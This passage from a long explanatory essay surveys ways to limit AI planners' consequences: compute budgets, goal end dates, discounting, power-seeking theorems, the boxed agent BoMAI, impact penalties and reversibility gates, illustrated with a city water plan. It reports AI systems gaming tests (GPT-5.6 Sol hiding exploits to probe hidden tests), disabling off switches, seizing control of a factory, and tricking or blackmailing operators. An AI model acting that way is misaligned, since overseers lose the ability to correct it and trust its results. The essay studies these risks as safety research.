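Figures from inside AI companies are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight, up from 23 and 13 percent in March. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that METR's chart greatly overstates what agents can do in real research. Both sets of figures could be accurate, because METR's tasks are mostly self-contained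 with clear criteria for success, while a company's own work is messier. For the messier work, a horizon of a few hours is a better guide than one of a week.

### How long agents actually run

The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that OpenAI also measured a rise in agent use from 0.5 to 5.7 "agent workdays" per researcher per day. OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous work as one workday, so this is an increase from 4 hours to about 46 per day, and much of the work must happen in parallel. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least sixteen.

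These are totals, so they don't show how long a single run lasts. Four agents could do 46 hours of work in runs of 11.5 hours each, and sixteen could do it in runs of less than three hours. A company that stopped every run after three hours might therefore not reduce the total.

Nor does the runtime, or the time a person would need, determine how far ahead the results matter. These invented tasks for the city show how the three quantities can differ:

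| Task | Agent's runtime | Time a skilled person needs | Consequence horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the software that opens tomorrow's gates | 20 minutes | 2 hours | 1 day |
| Choose a dam site from a shortlist | 1 minute | 1 hour | 50 years |
| Find tomorrow's pump timetable by trial and error in a slow simulator | 10 hours | 1 hour | 1 day |
| Draft the fifty-year water plan | 1 hour | 3 months | 50 years |

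An agent with a one-hour time horizon on METR's scale can make a choice that matters for fifty years. An agent with a longer time horizon can do harder work, such as drafting the whole plan instead of choosing one site, but its objective doesn't necessarily extend further into the future.

### A budget for the whole system

To limit all the computing behind a plan, a budget has to include every run that contributes to it. For a run r, the total is

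T(r) = b(r) + the sum of T(c) over every run c that r or its plan starts

where b(r) is the computing that r does itself. The same formula applies to each new run, so the total includes copies, copies of copies and any other systems they set up.

One way to enforce such a budget is to subtract the time a run gives its helpers from its own allowance. A program with 60 minutes could give three helpers ten minutes each and keep 30 for itself. The helpers could pass on part of their ten minutes to further runs, but the total would never exceed 60 minutes, however many levels there were. With a limit of one hour per run instead, the total could reach the 111,111 hours in the earlier example.

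The budget should count operations or money instead of elapsed time, since sixteen agents can do sixteen hours of work in an hour. OpenAI says its median researcher's use of agents came to $2,400 a day in October at list prices, and $23,000 at the 90th percentile. Such spending can be totalled across parallel runs, although one company's bill doesn't include work that an agent sends to another provider.

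The budget must also cover every run that uses the same notes. If the city gives its program a new hour every Monday but keeps last week's notes, the search can continue indefinitely. The city would have to set one budget for the whole water plan and count every run against it. Even if the runs share no notes, someone may compare their results and keep the best plan. The n in the best-of-n bound then has to include the plans from every run.

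The system that counts the computing has to be outside the agent's control. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. An agent that exploits bugs in a test might also exploit bugs in a budget counter, particularly if both run on the same machine with the same permissions. Training may reduce the risk. A commenter on Veedrac's story suggested that human raters could discourage a model from writing programs that call the model itself, though this could make it less useful.

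Delegated work is the hardest part to count because it has no natural boundary. In one of Veedrac's later examples, the owner restricts the model to helping with existing technologies. The model makes computers much better, which makes AI easier to build, and someone else builds a dangerous system. A counter on the first model would not include any of that system's computing. Similarly, if the city's plan recommends founding a hydrology institute, the institute could spend decades running simulations that never count toward the program's budget.

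Designers could reject any plan that starts, funds or hires another planner without giving it a share of the original computation budget. To apply this rule, they would have to predict the plan's effects, including how other people will respond to it. The rule is also a consequence limit, because it restricts what a plan may bring about. A computation limit can therefore cover delegated work only when combined with a consequence limit.

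## Does a goal with an end date limit what happens afterwards?

The simplest way to limit a plan's consequences is to give the goal an end date. Outcomes after that date don't affect a plan's score, so the planner has no reason to aim for later effects, but it also has no reason to avoid them.

Suppose the city wants its main reservoir full at the end of 2030. The objective is 1 if the reservoir is full on 31 December 2030 and 0 otherwise, so a plan's expected score is its probability of success. Plan A repairs leaks and rations water in summer. It succeeds with probability 0.950 and has no lasting effects. Plan B does the same but also pumps from an aquifer near the coast. Seawater then seeps in, and from 2032 the aquifer is permanently unusable. Plan B succeeds with probability 0.951, so the planner returns plan B.

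If a full reservoir is worth 100 million to the city, the extra 0.001 is worth 100,000. Plan B is therefore worse for the city if the later damage exceeds 100,000, but the planner would return it even if the damage were 10 billion.

If both plans had a probability of 0.950, the planner would have no reason to choose B, because its goal doesn't reward damage. But using up something of lasting value often helps achieve the goal before the end date. A city that is willing to drain aquifers, postpone repairs and borrow against future revenue has more ways to fill a reservoir than a city that isn't. When a planner compares many plans, the highest-scoring one may well take something from the years after the end date, which don't affect the score.

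*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) in which the same thing happens across space. An agent divides its resources among several regions of a universe. In the simplest version, each region contains bits, and the agent can burn a 1 in one region to turn a 0 into a 1 in another. If the agent gives a region no weight, it burns everything there that it can use elsewhere. If it gives the region some weight, it still burns bits there whenever the gain elsewhere is larger. The period after an end date is like a region with no weight, except that a planner can take from it only what is already within reach, such as groundwater or credit. The model also runs for a finite number of steps, so a finite horizon doesn't protect the neglected regions.

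If a goal ends on 31 December 2030, an agent still running the next day gets the same score whatever it does, so the goal no longer determines its behaviour. The agent may stop, but the pumps it started may keep running, because arranging to switch them off would have taken time in December and slightly reduced its chance of meeting the goal.

### Filling a cauldron by one o'clock

AI safety researchers call a goal a *task* if a system can achieve it as fully as possible while working on a limited part of the world, for a limited time and with limited effort. Making as many paperclips as possible is not a task, because more effort always brings more paperclips. Filling a cauldron sounds like a task, but in Disney's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, the broomstick that Mickey Mouse orders to fill one keeps fetching water until the workshop floods.

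Suppose Mickey had given the broomstick until one o'clock to fill the cauldron. Its objective is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 percent full at one o'clock and 0 otherwise. This objective concerns a single cauldron, has an end date, and can't exceed 1, so filling a second cauldron would not increase it.

The broomstick may still flood the workshop if it maximizes its expected score. It can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, because its camera or memory may be wrong, and another bucket makes success slightly more likely. If each round of effort removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt, the probability of success rises from 0.9 to 0.99, then 0.999, and so on. The cap on the value of success doesn't prevent this, because every further round still raises the expected score by making success more likely.

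The time limit restricts how long the broomstick can work, but not how much it can do in that time. If one broomstick started at ten o'clock and every broomstick could build another every ten minutes, there would be 262,144 by one o'clock.

A penalty for effort would help. If each round lowered the broomstick's score by 0.0001, it would stop after three rounds, because the fourth would add only 0.00009. But the penalty has to cover everything the plan uses, because a penalty on only the broomstick's own trips would give it a reason to send other broomsticks.

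Satisficing removes the incentive to seek more certainty than a set threshold requires. The broomstick could accept any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of filling the cauldron to 90 percent, carry it out and stop.

The rule still accepts plans that do far too much. Flooding the workshop also has a more than 95 percent chance of filling the cauldron, and so might a plan that destroys the world at two o'clock. In the city's case, plans A and B both meet a threshold of 0.95, and the planner returns whichever it finds first. If a cautious official raised the threshold to 0.9505, only plan B would qualify. A high threshold can therefore lead the planner to the same plan a maximizer would have chosen.

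The threshold also applies only to the main goal. If one component of the system tries to use memory as efficiently as possible, that component still has a goal without a limit.

### Checking without end

Bostrom described a similar problem in *Superintelligence*. An AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips might never stop working, because there is always some chance that it has miscounted or has false memories. It could keep building more equipment to check.

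People rarely behave like this, partly because checking one thing takes time away from their other goals. Some of their goals, such as preserving wildlife, also conflict with using up every resource. But an AI might have goals without such conflicts. If it wanted only a designer suit, a handbag and a watch, it could keep looking for evidence that they were fakes.

One proposed solution is to limit a goal in scale and time. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagined an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Improving its own intelligence or hoarding resources would only delay the milk, so it has no reason to do either. Once the milk arrives, however, the AI might turn the Earth into computers to confirm the delivery. A goal of delivering milk within the next ten minutes avoids this, because after ten minutes the AI has either succeeded or failed.

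The argument works because checking helps only if the AI can still correct a mistake. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the milk is missing, a 90 percent chance that a check would reveal this, and an 80 percent chance of then fetching more in time. The check raises the probability of success by 0.72 percentage points. Once the ten minutes are over, the chance of fetching more in time is zero, and so is the value of checking. If the goal were instead to deliver the milk as soon as possible, a late correction would still help.

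However, the score must depend on the milk itself, not on a record of the delivery. If someone can alter the record next week, the score can still change then. The wording of a goal can also undo the limits. "Make ten paperclips a day as efficiently as possible" limits the number of paperclips, but it may not limit the effort that goes into improving efficiency.

The problem with the cauldron remains until the end date, and how serious it is depends on how much the system can do by then. A system may be unable to take over a power grid in ten minutes but able to do so in three months. An AI limited to three-month plans might still treat people as a threat to those plans, for instance because they could build a rival AI in that time. It would have no use for colonies around other stars, because it couldn't reach them in time, but it might still cut off the electricity supply.

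The proposal extends to goals that recur, such as making exactly ten million paperclips every year. Taking over the Earth to recount this year's paperclips could provoke human resistance or cause a geological disaster, and either might interrupt next year's production. Even if both are unlikely, they are more likely than a mistake that survives thousands of recounts. This is a good argument against endless recounting, but a miscount is not the only risk that a takeover could reduce. People might also close the factory, and an AI with a target for every future year has a reason to prevent that.

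### Power that pays off later

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance before each new year of production that the factory's owners will close it for good. At the start, the AI can try to seize control. If it succeeds, the factory runs until the goal's end date. If it fails, the owners close the factory immediately. The AI's score is the number of years in which it meets the target.

| Years that count | Expected score without a takeover | Chance of success at which a takeover breaks even |
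|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 9.6 | 96% |
| 50 | 39.5 | 79% |
| 100 | 63.4 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

An AI whose goal covers one year has nothing to gain from a takeover, because the factory will run that year anyway. If the goal covers a thousand years, a takeover is worthwhile when its chance of success exceeds one in ten. An end date therefore removes the incentive to gain power that would help only after that date. It also makes power that takes years to build up less useful, because fewer years remain to use it.

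An end date deters an AI from seizing power only if it comes too soon for the AI to benefit much from that power. An AI that is almost certain to succeed would attempt a takeover even if its goal ended after ten years. Human resistance therefore becomes a weaker deterrent as AI systems become more capable.

Very distant end dates have little commercial value, since hardly anyone today would pay for an AI that plans billions of years ahead. But customers may find each extension from minutes to days to years useful, which gives competing developers a reason to keep setting later dates.

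### Discounting and the power-seeking theorems

A discount factor also reduces the value of later power, but gradually. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies what agents with many different goals would have in common. It defines the power of a state as the average, over possible reward functions, of how well an agent could do from there, leaving out the reward for the current state and scaling the result so that it doesn't grow with the horizon. If each state's reward is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can choose between staying where it is and moving to a second state, the power is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

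No action is best for every goal, so Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider all the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. An action "tends" to be optimal compared with another if at least as many of these arrangements favour it as favour the other.

When the discount factor is zero, only the next reward matters, so an action that keeps more options open is no more likely to be optimal than one that doesn't, provided every state's reward comes from the same distribution. Turner and colleagues prove that, for discount factors from 0 to 1, agents tend to keep their options open when one action offers a copy of everything the other offers. But few environments have the exact symmetry this result requires.

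The more widely applicable power-seeking theorems assume a discount factor of 1, which means the agent maximizes its average reward over an endless future. Such agents tend to avoid shutdown, because shutdown is a single final state and staying active leads to many others. In Pac-Man, for example, an agent can reach thousands of final patterns of behaviour if it avoids the nearest ghost. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* explains that an earlier paper's theorems also applied to agents that don't discount the future.

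The results are weaker for discount factors just below 1. Power changes continuously with the discount factor, so an action that gains more power when the factor is 1 also does so when it is close to 1. Turner and colleagues do not prove that the same action also tends to be optimal when the factor is close to 1, and leave that to future work. They only conjecture that agents with discount factors near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

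A small example gives a sense of the effect. An agent can shut down and receive one fixed reward at every later step, or it can go on. If it goes on, it passes through one state and then stays in the best of nine others. All the rewards are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Going on is better when

r₀ < (1 − γ)·r₁ + γ·m

where r₀ is the reward for shutdown, r₁ the reward for the state in between, and m the highest of the nine. Since r₀ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that it is lower equals the average of the right-hand side. On average r₁ is 1/2 and m is 9/10, so going on is optimal with probability (1 − γ)/2 + 0.9γ. If the agent has to pass through ten states before it can choose, γ¹⁰ takes the place of γ.

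| Discount factor | Going on is optimal, choice after one state | Going on is optimal, choice after ten states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 50.04% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 64% |
| 0.98 | 89% | 83% |
| 1 (no discounting) | 90% | 90% |

A discount factor of 0.5 removes half the advantage of options that open after one state and almost all the advantage of options that open after ten. Unlike an end date, it never reduces the weight of the future to zero. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward fifty steps away counts for about 0.5 percent as much as the same reward now, so a gain about 200 times as large would make up for the delay.

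The same discount factor applies to harm. Even if the objective counts later damage, damage that comes fifty steps later has only 0.5 percent of the weight of immediate damage. A designer who lowers the discount factor to make distant power less attractive therefore also weakens the objective's protection against lasting damage.

### Thorstad's criticism

Thorstad argues that these theorems give little support to the claim that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity permanently. That claim requires agents to pursue power to a catastrophic degree, not just to find it useful. Money helps with many goals, but most people wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because they also care about other people and the law. The theorems mainly concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Even an agent that shuts itself down can count as seeking power in the technical sense if it values shutdown most.

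Thorstad also criticizes the method of counting goals. Someone who meets an old lady could help, insult, mug or murder her. Most ways of rearranging the values of these four acts would rank a bad one highest, but this doesn't make a person with ordinary morals likely to harm her. Similarly, designers don't choose reward functions at random. Thorstad adds that the theorems assume AI systems are sophisticated enough to overpower humanity, but model them with simple reinforcement learning that leaves out moral understanding.

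Another of Thorstad's examples replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most goals favour going there. If agents would go there, designers could easily use Dreamland instead of shutdown. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would treat all these states as much the same, but then the number of states no longer explains why agents would avoid shutdown.

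The objection to counting is strong because the result depends on how someone divides the world into states. Turner and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, that the theorems cover only optimal behaviour in finite environments, and that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others.

The case for end dates doesn't depend on counting goals, though. In the paperclip factory, the goal is known, and we can calculate how a longer horizon makes a takeover more attractive. Thorstad's point about designers still applies, since they could also give weight to the owners' right to close the factory. Whether a long horizon is dangerous therefore depends on what else the objective includes.

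### A sealed room and a short episode

An agent whose goal has an end date can still gain power that is useful before that date. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) addresses this problem with a physical barrier. Its agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI chooses its text to maximize the total reward for the current episode, which has a fixed number of steps.

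If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the remaining steps earn zero reward. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, when the rewards for that episode are already fixed, so it gains nothing from power outside the room.

The design needs both the barrier and the short episode. If BoMAI also cared about later episodes, it could persuade the operator to do something outside that would bring it more reward in the next episode. If the room were open, BoMAI could act outside during the episode and perhaps take control of its own rewards.

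BoMAI remembers earlier episodes but uses them only to learn. In some episodes a human mentor chooses its actions, though the mentor does this less often over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

A remaining difficulty is that BoMAI might model its reward as the number stored in the computer's memory, rather than what the operator typed. It would then have an incentive to trick the operator into getting someone to change that number after the episode. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models of the reward fit everything BoMAI has observed.

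Cohen and colleagues make BoMAI favour world models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that uses ℓ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, ten extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of 1,024. A model in which outside events affect the rewards must track the outside world during the episode, which should take extra memory. Other models can represent the outside world as frozen until the door opens and update it afterwards.

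They call a world model benign if its rewards don't depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode have caused. Their safety theorem states that, as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. The theorem has several assumptions:

- BoMAI gives the true model of the world, and the mentor's true way of acting, some probability from the start.
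- Any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one.
- Nobody tampers with the computer, and no information leaves the room during an episode.

The memory assumption is the least certain. Cohen and colleagues support it with a public reinforcement learning leaderboard, where the better programs used more memory in larger environments. This evidence is only indirect, because the theorem compares different models of the same world. The first assumption makes BoMAI impossible to build as described, because BoMAI would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives.

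The guarantee also applies only in the long run. Cohen and colleagues argue that before then, BoMAI will quickly learn that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it has learned enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. That seems plausible, but they don't prove it.

They also consider blackmail. BoMAI could demand a high reward and threaten to cause damage outside, and since it doesn't care about the outside world, it would have no reason to withdraw the threat. They reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This works only if the operator recognizes which actions to avoid, though an operator who has just been threatened should at least be suspicious.

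Even a perfectly benign BoMAI aims to convince the operator rather than to be correct. Cohen and colleagues suggest that operators could learn from faulty answers and use later episodes to ask for the best arguments against a proposal. This is a reasonable way to improve answers whose faults soon become visible, but the faults in a fifty-year water plan may take decades to appear. If plan B would ruin an aquifer but looks slightly more convincing than plan A, BoMAI will write plan B, and the operator will take it out of the room. BoMAI gains nothing from the damage, but only the operator's judgement, or a penalty on later side effects, would keep the city from causing it.

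## Can the reach of a plan be limited directly?

Designers can give a planner a reason to avoid side effects by subtracting points for them. An *impact penalty* has the general form

score of a plan = U − λ·D

U is the plan's score under the original objective. D measures how much the plan changes the world compared with a *baseline*, a state of the world that the designers choose. The weight λ (lambda) is the number of points subtracted for each unit of change.

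### Putting a price on the aquifer

In the earlier reservoir example, plan A (leak repairs and rationing) succeeds with probability 0.950. Plan B, which also pumps the coastal aquifer until seawater ruins it, succeeds with probability 0.951. Suppose doing nothing new succeeds with probability 0.600.

Let D be the sum of the changes to each of the region's water sources over the next fifty years, as a share of the region's total supply. Rationing slightly alters the river's flow for a few summers, so D is 0.01 for plan A. Losing the aquifer adds 0.20, so D is 0.21 for plan B.

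| λ | Do nothing new | Plan A | Plan B | The planner returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.9500 | 0.9510 | Plan B |
| 0.001 | 0.600 | 0.9500 | 0.9508 | Plan B |
| 0.01 | 0.600 | 0.9499 | 0.9489 | Plan A |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.940 | 0.741 | Plan A |
| 40 | 0.600 | 0.550 | −7.449 | Do nothing new |

Plan A scores highest for any λ between 0.005 and 35. This range is wide but depends on which plans are available. If pumping raised the chance of success to 0.990, λ would have to be above 0.2 to keep the planner from choosing to pump. A designer who doesn't know which plans the planner will find can't calculate these limits in advance.

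The choice of baseline matters too. Suppose farmers elsewhere in the region are about to open wells that will use 10 percent of the total supply. Plan C is plan A plus buying the farmers' land to stop them. The purchase takes money from leak repairs, so plan C succeeds with probability 0.940.

If the baseline is the region as it was in 2026, the farmers' wells count as a change. D is then 0.11 for plan A and 0.01 for plan C. With λ at 1, plan A scores 0.840 and plan C scores 0.930, so the planner chooses plan C and stops the farmers, although nobody asked it to. If the baseline is what would have happened without a plan, D is 0.01 for plan A and 0.11 for plan C. Plan A then scores 0.940 and plan C scores 0.830, so the planner chooses plan A. This baseline avoids the interference, but it requires estimating a future that never happens.

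### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

The measure D above works only if the designers know that water sources are what they should protect. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a measure that doesn't need a list of things to protect. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalizes actions that change how well it could achieve them:

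Penalty(s, a) = the sum over all extra goals i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Q_i(s, a) is the highest total discounted reward the agent could still earn for goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent then maximizes

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where R is the original reward and Scale(s) is the sum of the values Q_i(s, ∅). Suppose the extra goals are irrigating farms, preserving a wetland and bottling spring water, and that doing nothing leaves attainable scores of 10, 5 and 5. If pumping changes these to 6, 4 and 5, the penalty is 5 and the scale is 20. With λ at 0.67, the agent loses about 0.17 points.

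The extra goals don't have to include the one the designers care about. Breaking a vase makes every goal that involves the vase harder to achieve, so protecting a few goals tends to protect many others. In their experiments, Turner and colleagues generated the extra goals at random. They usually used 30, but found that five were enough.

The method was tested in five small grid worlds, with episodes of at most 20 steps. The agent was supposed to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a vase back on a conveyor belt after rescuing it, and stopping a pallet already on its way to someone.

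| Version | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Full method | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Baseline: the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Baseline: never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Penalty for losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| No lookahead | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

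The full method uses a *stepwise* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. With the starting state as the baseline instead, the agent stopped the pallet, just as the city's planner stopped the farmers. With "never having acted" as the baseline, the agent rescued the vase and earned its reward, then put the vase back on the belt to be destroyed because an intact vase would have kept adding to the penalty.

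The method penalizes gains in an agent's ability to achieve goals as well as losses. A penalty for losses alone doesn't deter an agent from disabling its off switch, because doing so leaves it better able to achieve nearly every goal than being switched off would.

The version without lookahead failed the same test because the shutdown came two steps later. An extra goal might, for example, give one point for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now would be worth 250 points, while doing nothing for one step would be worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for disabling it now is therefore only 1 before scaling. The full method simulates doing nothing for several more steps, until the agent is off and can earn no more points, which makes the penalty very large.

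Turner and colleagues also found that the agent never reached its goal when λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced the attainable score for every extra goal to zero. The penalty then equalled the scale, so the agent's reward for finishing was 1 − λ. They suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

These worlds were tiny, and the agents that looked ahead had perfect models of them. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that the method scales to more complex environments.

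### Preserving possible future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, started from the idea that side effects matter because people may want to do something else in the same place later. Their agent earns extra reward for leaving possible future tasks achievable. Each future task is to reach some state of the world, and all states are equally likely to be the target. When the current task ends in state s, the agent receives

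β · the average over all tasks i of γ^N_i(s)

N_i(s) is the number of steps needed to complete task i from s, γ is the discount factor, and β sets the importance of future tasks. (Before the current task ends, the agent receives 1 − γ times this amount at every step.)

On its own, this reward encourages interference. In one test world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer who will eat it. Eating the sushi rules out every future task that involves it, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues replaced N_i(s) with the larger of N_i(s) and N_i(s′), where s′ is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing from the start.

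Suppose γ is 0.9 and a future project would take four years if the city did nothing now. The project is then worth 0.9⁴, or 0.66. A plan that lengthens the project to ten years reduces its value to 0.35. A plan that shortens it to two years leaves its value at 0.66, so the planner gains nothing by improving on the baseline. If the project would be impossible even if the city did nothing now, it is worth zero under every plan.

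When outcomes are certain, this reward creates the same incentives as a penalty for making future tasks slower or impossible. However, it ignores gains in the agent's ability to do those tasks. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, no future task counts, so the agent loses no reward by disabling its off switch.

Krakovna and colleagues compared it with a simpler reward for *reversibility*, which the agent receives for remaining able to return to the starting state. The table gives the average number of unwanted effects per episode in the sushi world, two worlds with a vase and a box in the way, and two versions of a box-pushing puzzle.

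| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Puzzle with 2 boxes | Puzzle with 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, learned | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility reward failed whenever the task required an irreversible step. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs. After that it can't return to the starting state, so it loses no further reward if it also sets fire to the kitchen.

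The exact method ran out of memory on the largest puzzle. A small neural network that estimated the values could handle it, but caused about one side effect per episode. In these worlds, the less demanding calculation therefore came with a weaker limit on consequences. The comparison is imperfect because the learned version also used a lower discount factor and, on the puzzles, trained for fewer episodes.

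The two methods use different baselines, and each has a weakness. In an example by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A stepwise baseline with lookahead penalizes opening the door, which the agent has to do anyway. Once the door is open, the baseline of doing nothing includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Likewise, once the city's pumps are running, a stepwise baseline includes the loss of the aquifer.

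A baseline that starts before the agent acts gives the agent a reason to close the door, but may also give it a reason to put a rescued vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues prefer this baseline. To keep the agent from putting the vase back, they would reward it for every state in which the vase is safe. They leave open how to choose the "do nothing" policy.

Chance makes the comparison harder still. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that someone will walk in and knock over the vase. The agent should accept the broken vase if that person was going to come, but not otherwise. The designers would have to know whether the person would have come, and Krakovna and colleagues don't see how they could know this outside a simulation.

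### Penalties for language-model agents

Nobody can compute exact values of Q_i for an agent that writes software or answers email. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of Turner's penalty but replaces those values with ratings from several overseers, which can be smaller language models. The penalty is the total difference between their ratings of an action and their ratings of a cautious fallback, such as doing nothing.

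Their method also adjusts λ during use:

new λ = old λ + η · (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the last action was harmful and 0 if it was not, α is the rate of harm the designers will tolerate, and η is the step size. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.1, a harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel the effect of one harmful action, which keeps the rate near one in twenty. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate won't exceed α if the fallback is always harmless and the overseers always rate other actions at least slightly differently from it.

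They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games with labels for unethical actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rated its options. Without the penalty, the player committed avoidable violations in 21.5 percent of steps in one game and scored 54 points. With a target of 10 percent, violations fell to 10.9 percent and the score to 49. With a target of 5 percent, violations fell to 6.2 percent and the score to 39.5. In a separate programming test, the method also kept unwanted behaviour close to the target, but the agent solved fewer problems under stricter targets.

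Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, because it controls an average rate. The method also needs someone to observe the harm. If the harm appears D decisions late, their bound on the average rate rises by D/(t + 1) after t decisions. For a city that makes one decision a week and learns of the damage fifty years later, D is 2,600. The bound would guarantee nothing for the first fifty years, and the extra term would take about 5,000 years to fall to one percentage point.

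### The forecast behind the limit

In the report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Carlsmith observes that people want AI systems to avoid causing harm, even harm that occurs long after a task is finished. A company that trains a model to be harmless wants it to refuse to help build a bomb, even one that won't be set off for a decade. A system also shouldn't complete a short task in a way that poisons the drinking water a century later.

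A planner can keep such long-run effects small only if someone predicts them. An impact penalty therefore has a separate horizon from the objective's. If the planner computes D only up to 2030, when the city's objective ends, D doesn't include the loss of the aquifer in 2032. Plans A and B then have the same penalty, and the planner again chooses plan B at every λ that lets it act at all. The city needs a fifty-year forecast to make the planner safe for the next fifty years, even though the planner's goal covers only four.

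The two kinds of limit can therefore work against each other. Suppose a plan for storing waste has a 1 in 200 chance of poisoning the groundwater, and the plan is rejected if this happens in even one of the planner's simulations. If the planner has time to simulate only 50 futures, it will miss the danger 78 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent if it can simulate 1,000.

Choosing among many plans makes this worse. If ten such plans are slightly cheaper than the safe one, a planner that runs 50 simulations of each will almost certainly find and return one that looks harmless. With 1,000 simulations of each, the chance is about 6 percent. More simulations help only if the world model includes how the poison spreads. If the model leaves out the possibility of a leak, the planner will give the plan no penalty, however long it runs.

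People can forecast a plan's effects instead of leaving that to the planner. Carlsmith suggests that they could avoid bad long-term outcomes by reasoning about the effects of a system's proposals. The bomb is the easier case, because anyone who recognizes a bomb knows why the model should refuse, without predicting when or where someone will use it. The poisoned water is harder because the cause may be an ordinary-looking decision about pipes or waste, and a reviewer has to know some chemistry and geology to see the danger.

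### Reversible steps

Some limits need less foresight because they apply to what the planner does now, such as allowing only steps that people can undo. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for fully undoing an AI agent's action. There must be a complete record of the earlier state, the agent must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. Sending a confidential report to a newspaper fails the last condition even if the agent can delete the message.

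Undoing an action can also cause damage. In their tests, undoing the agent's edit by restoring the earlier version of a file also erased changes that someone else had made since. Pumping the coastal aquifer fails the second condition, because the city can record how salty the water was but can't remove the seawater. To apply this rule, engineers need to know that seawater can get in, but they don't have to predict when it will or how much the damage will cost.

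Allowing only reversible steps can make an agent much less useful. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that blocks an agent's action unless the gate can find a good enough way to reverse that action. They tested it with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Average task scores rose in only eight of the eighteen combinations of model and company. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, improved from 0.29 to 0.47 on airline tasks, while the larger gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21 on retail tasks. The scores don't measure how much harm the gate prevented. For the city, a strict version of this rule would exclude the reservoir, because nobody can easily restore a flooded valley.

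### Restricted means

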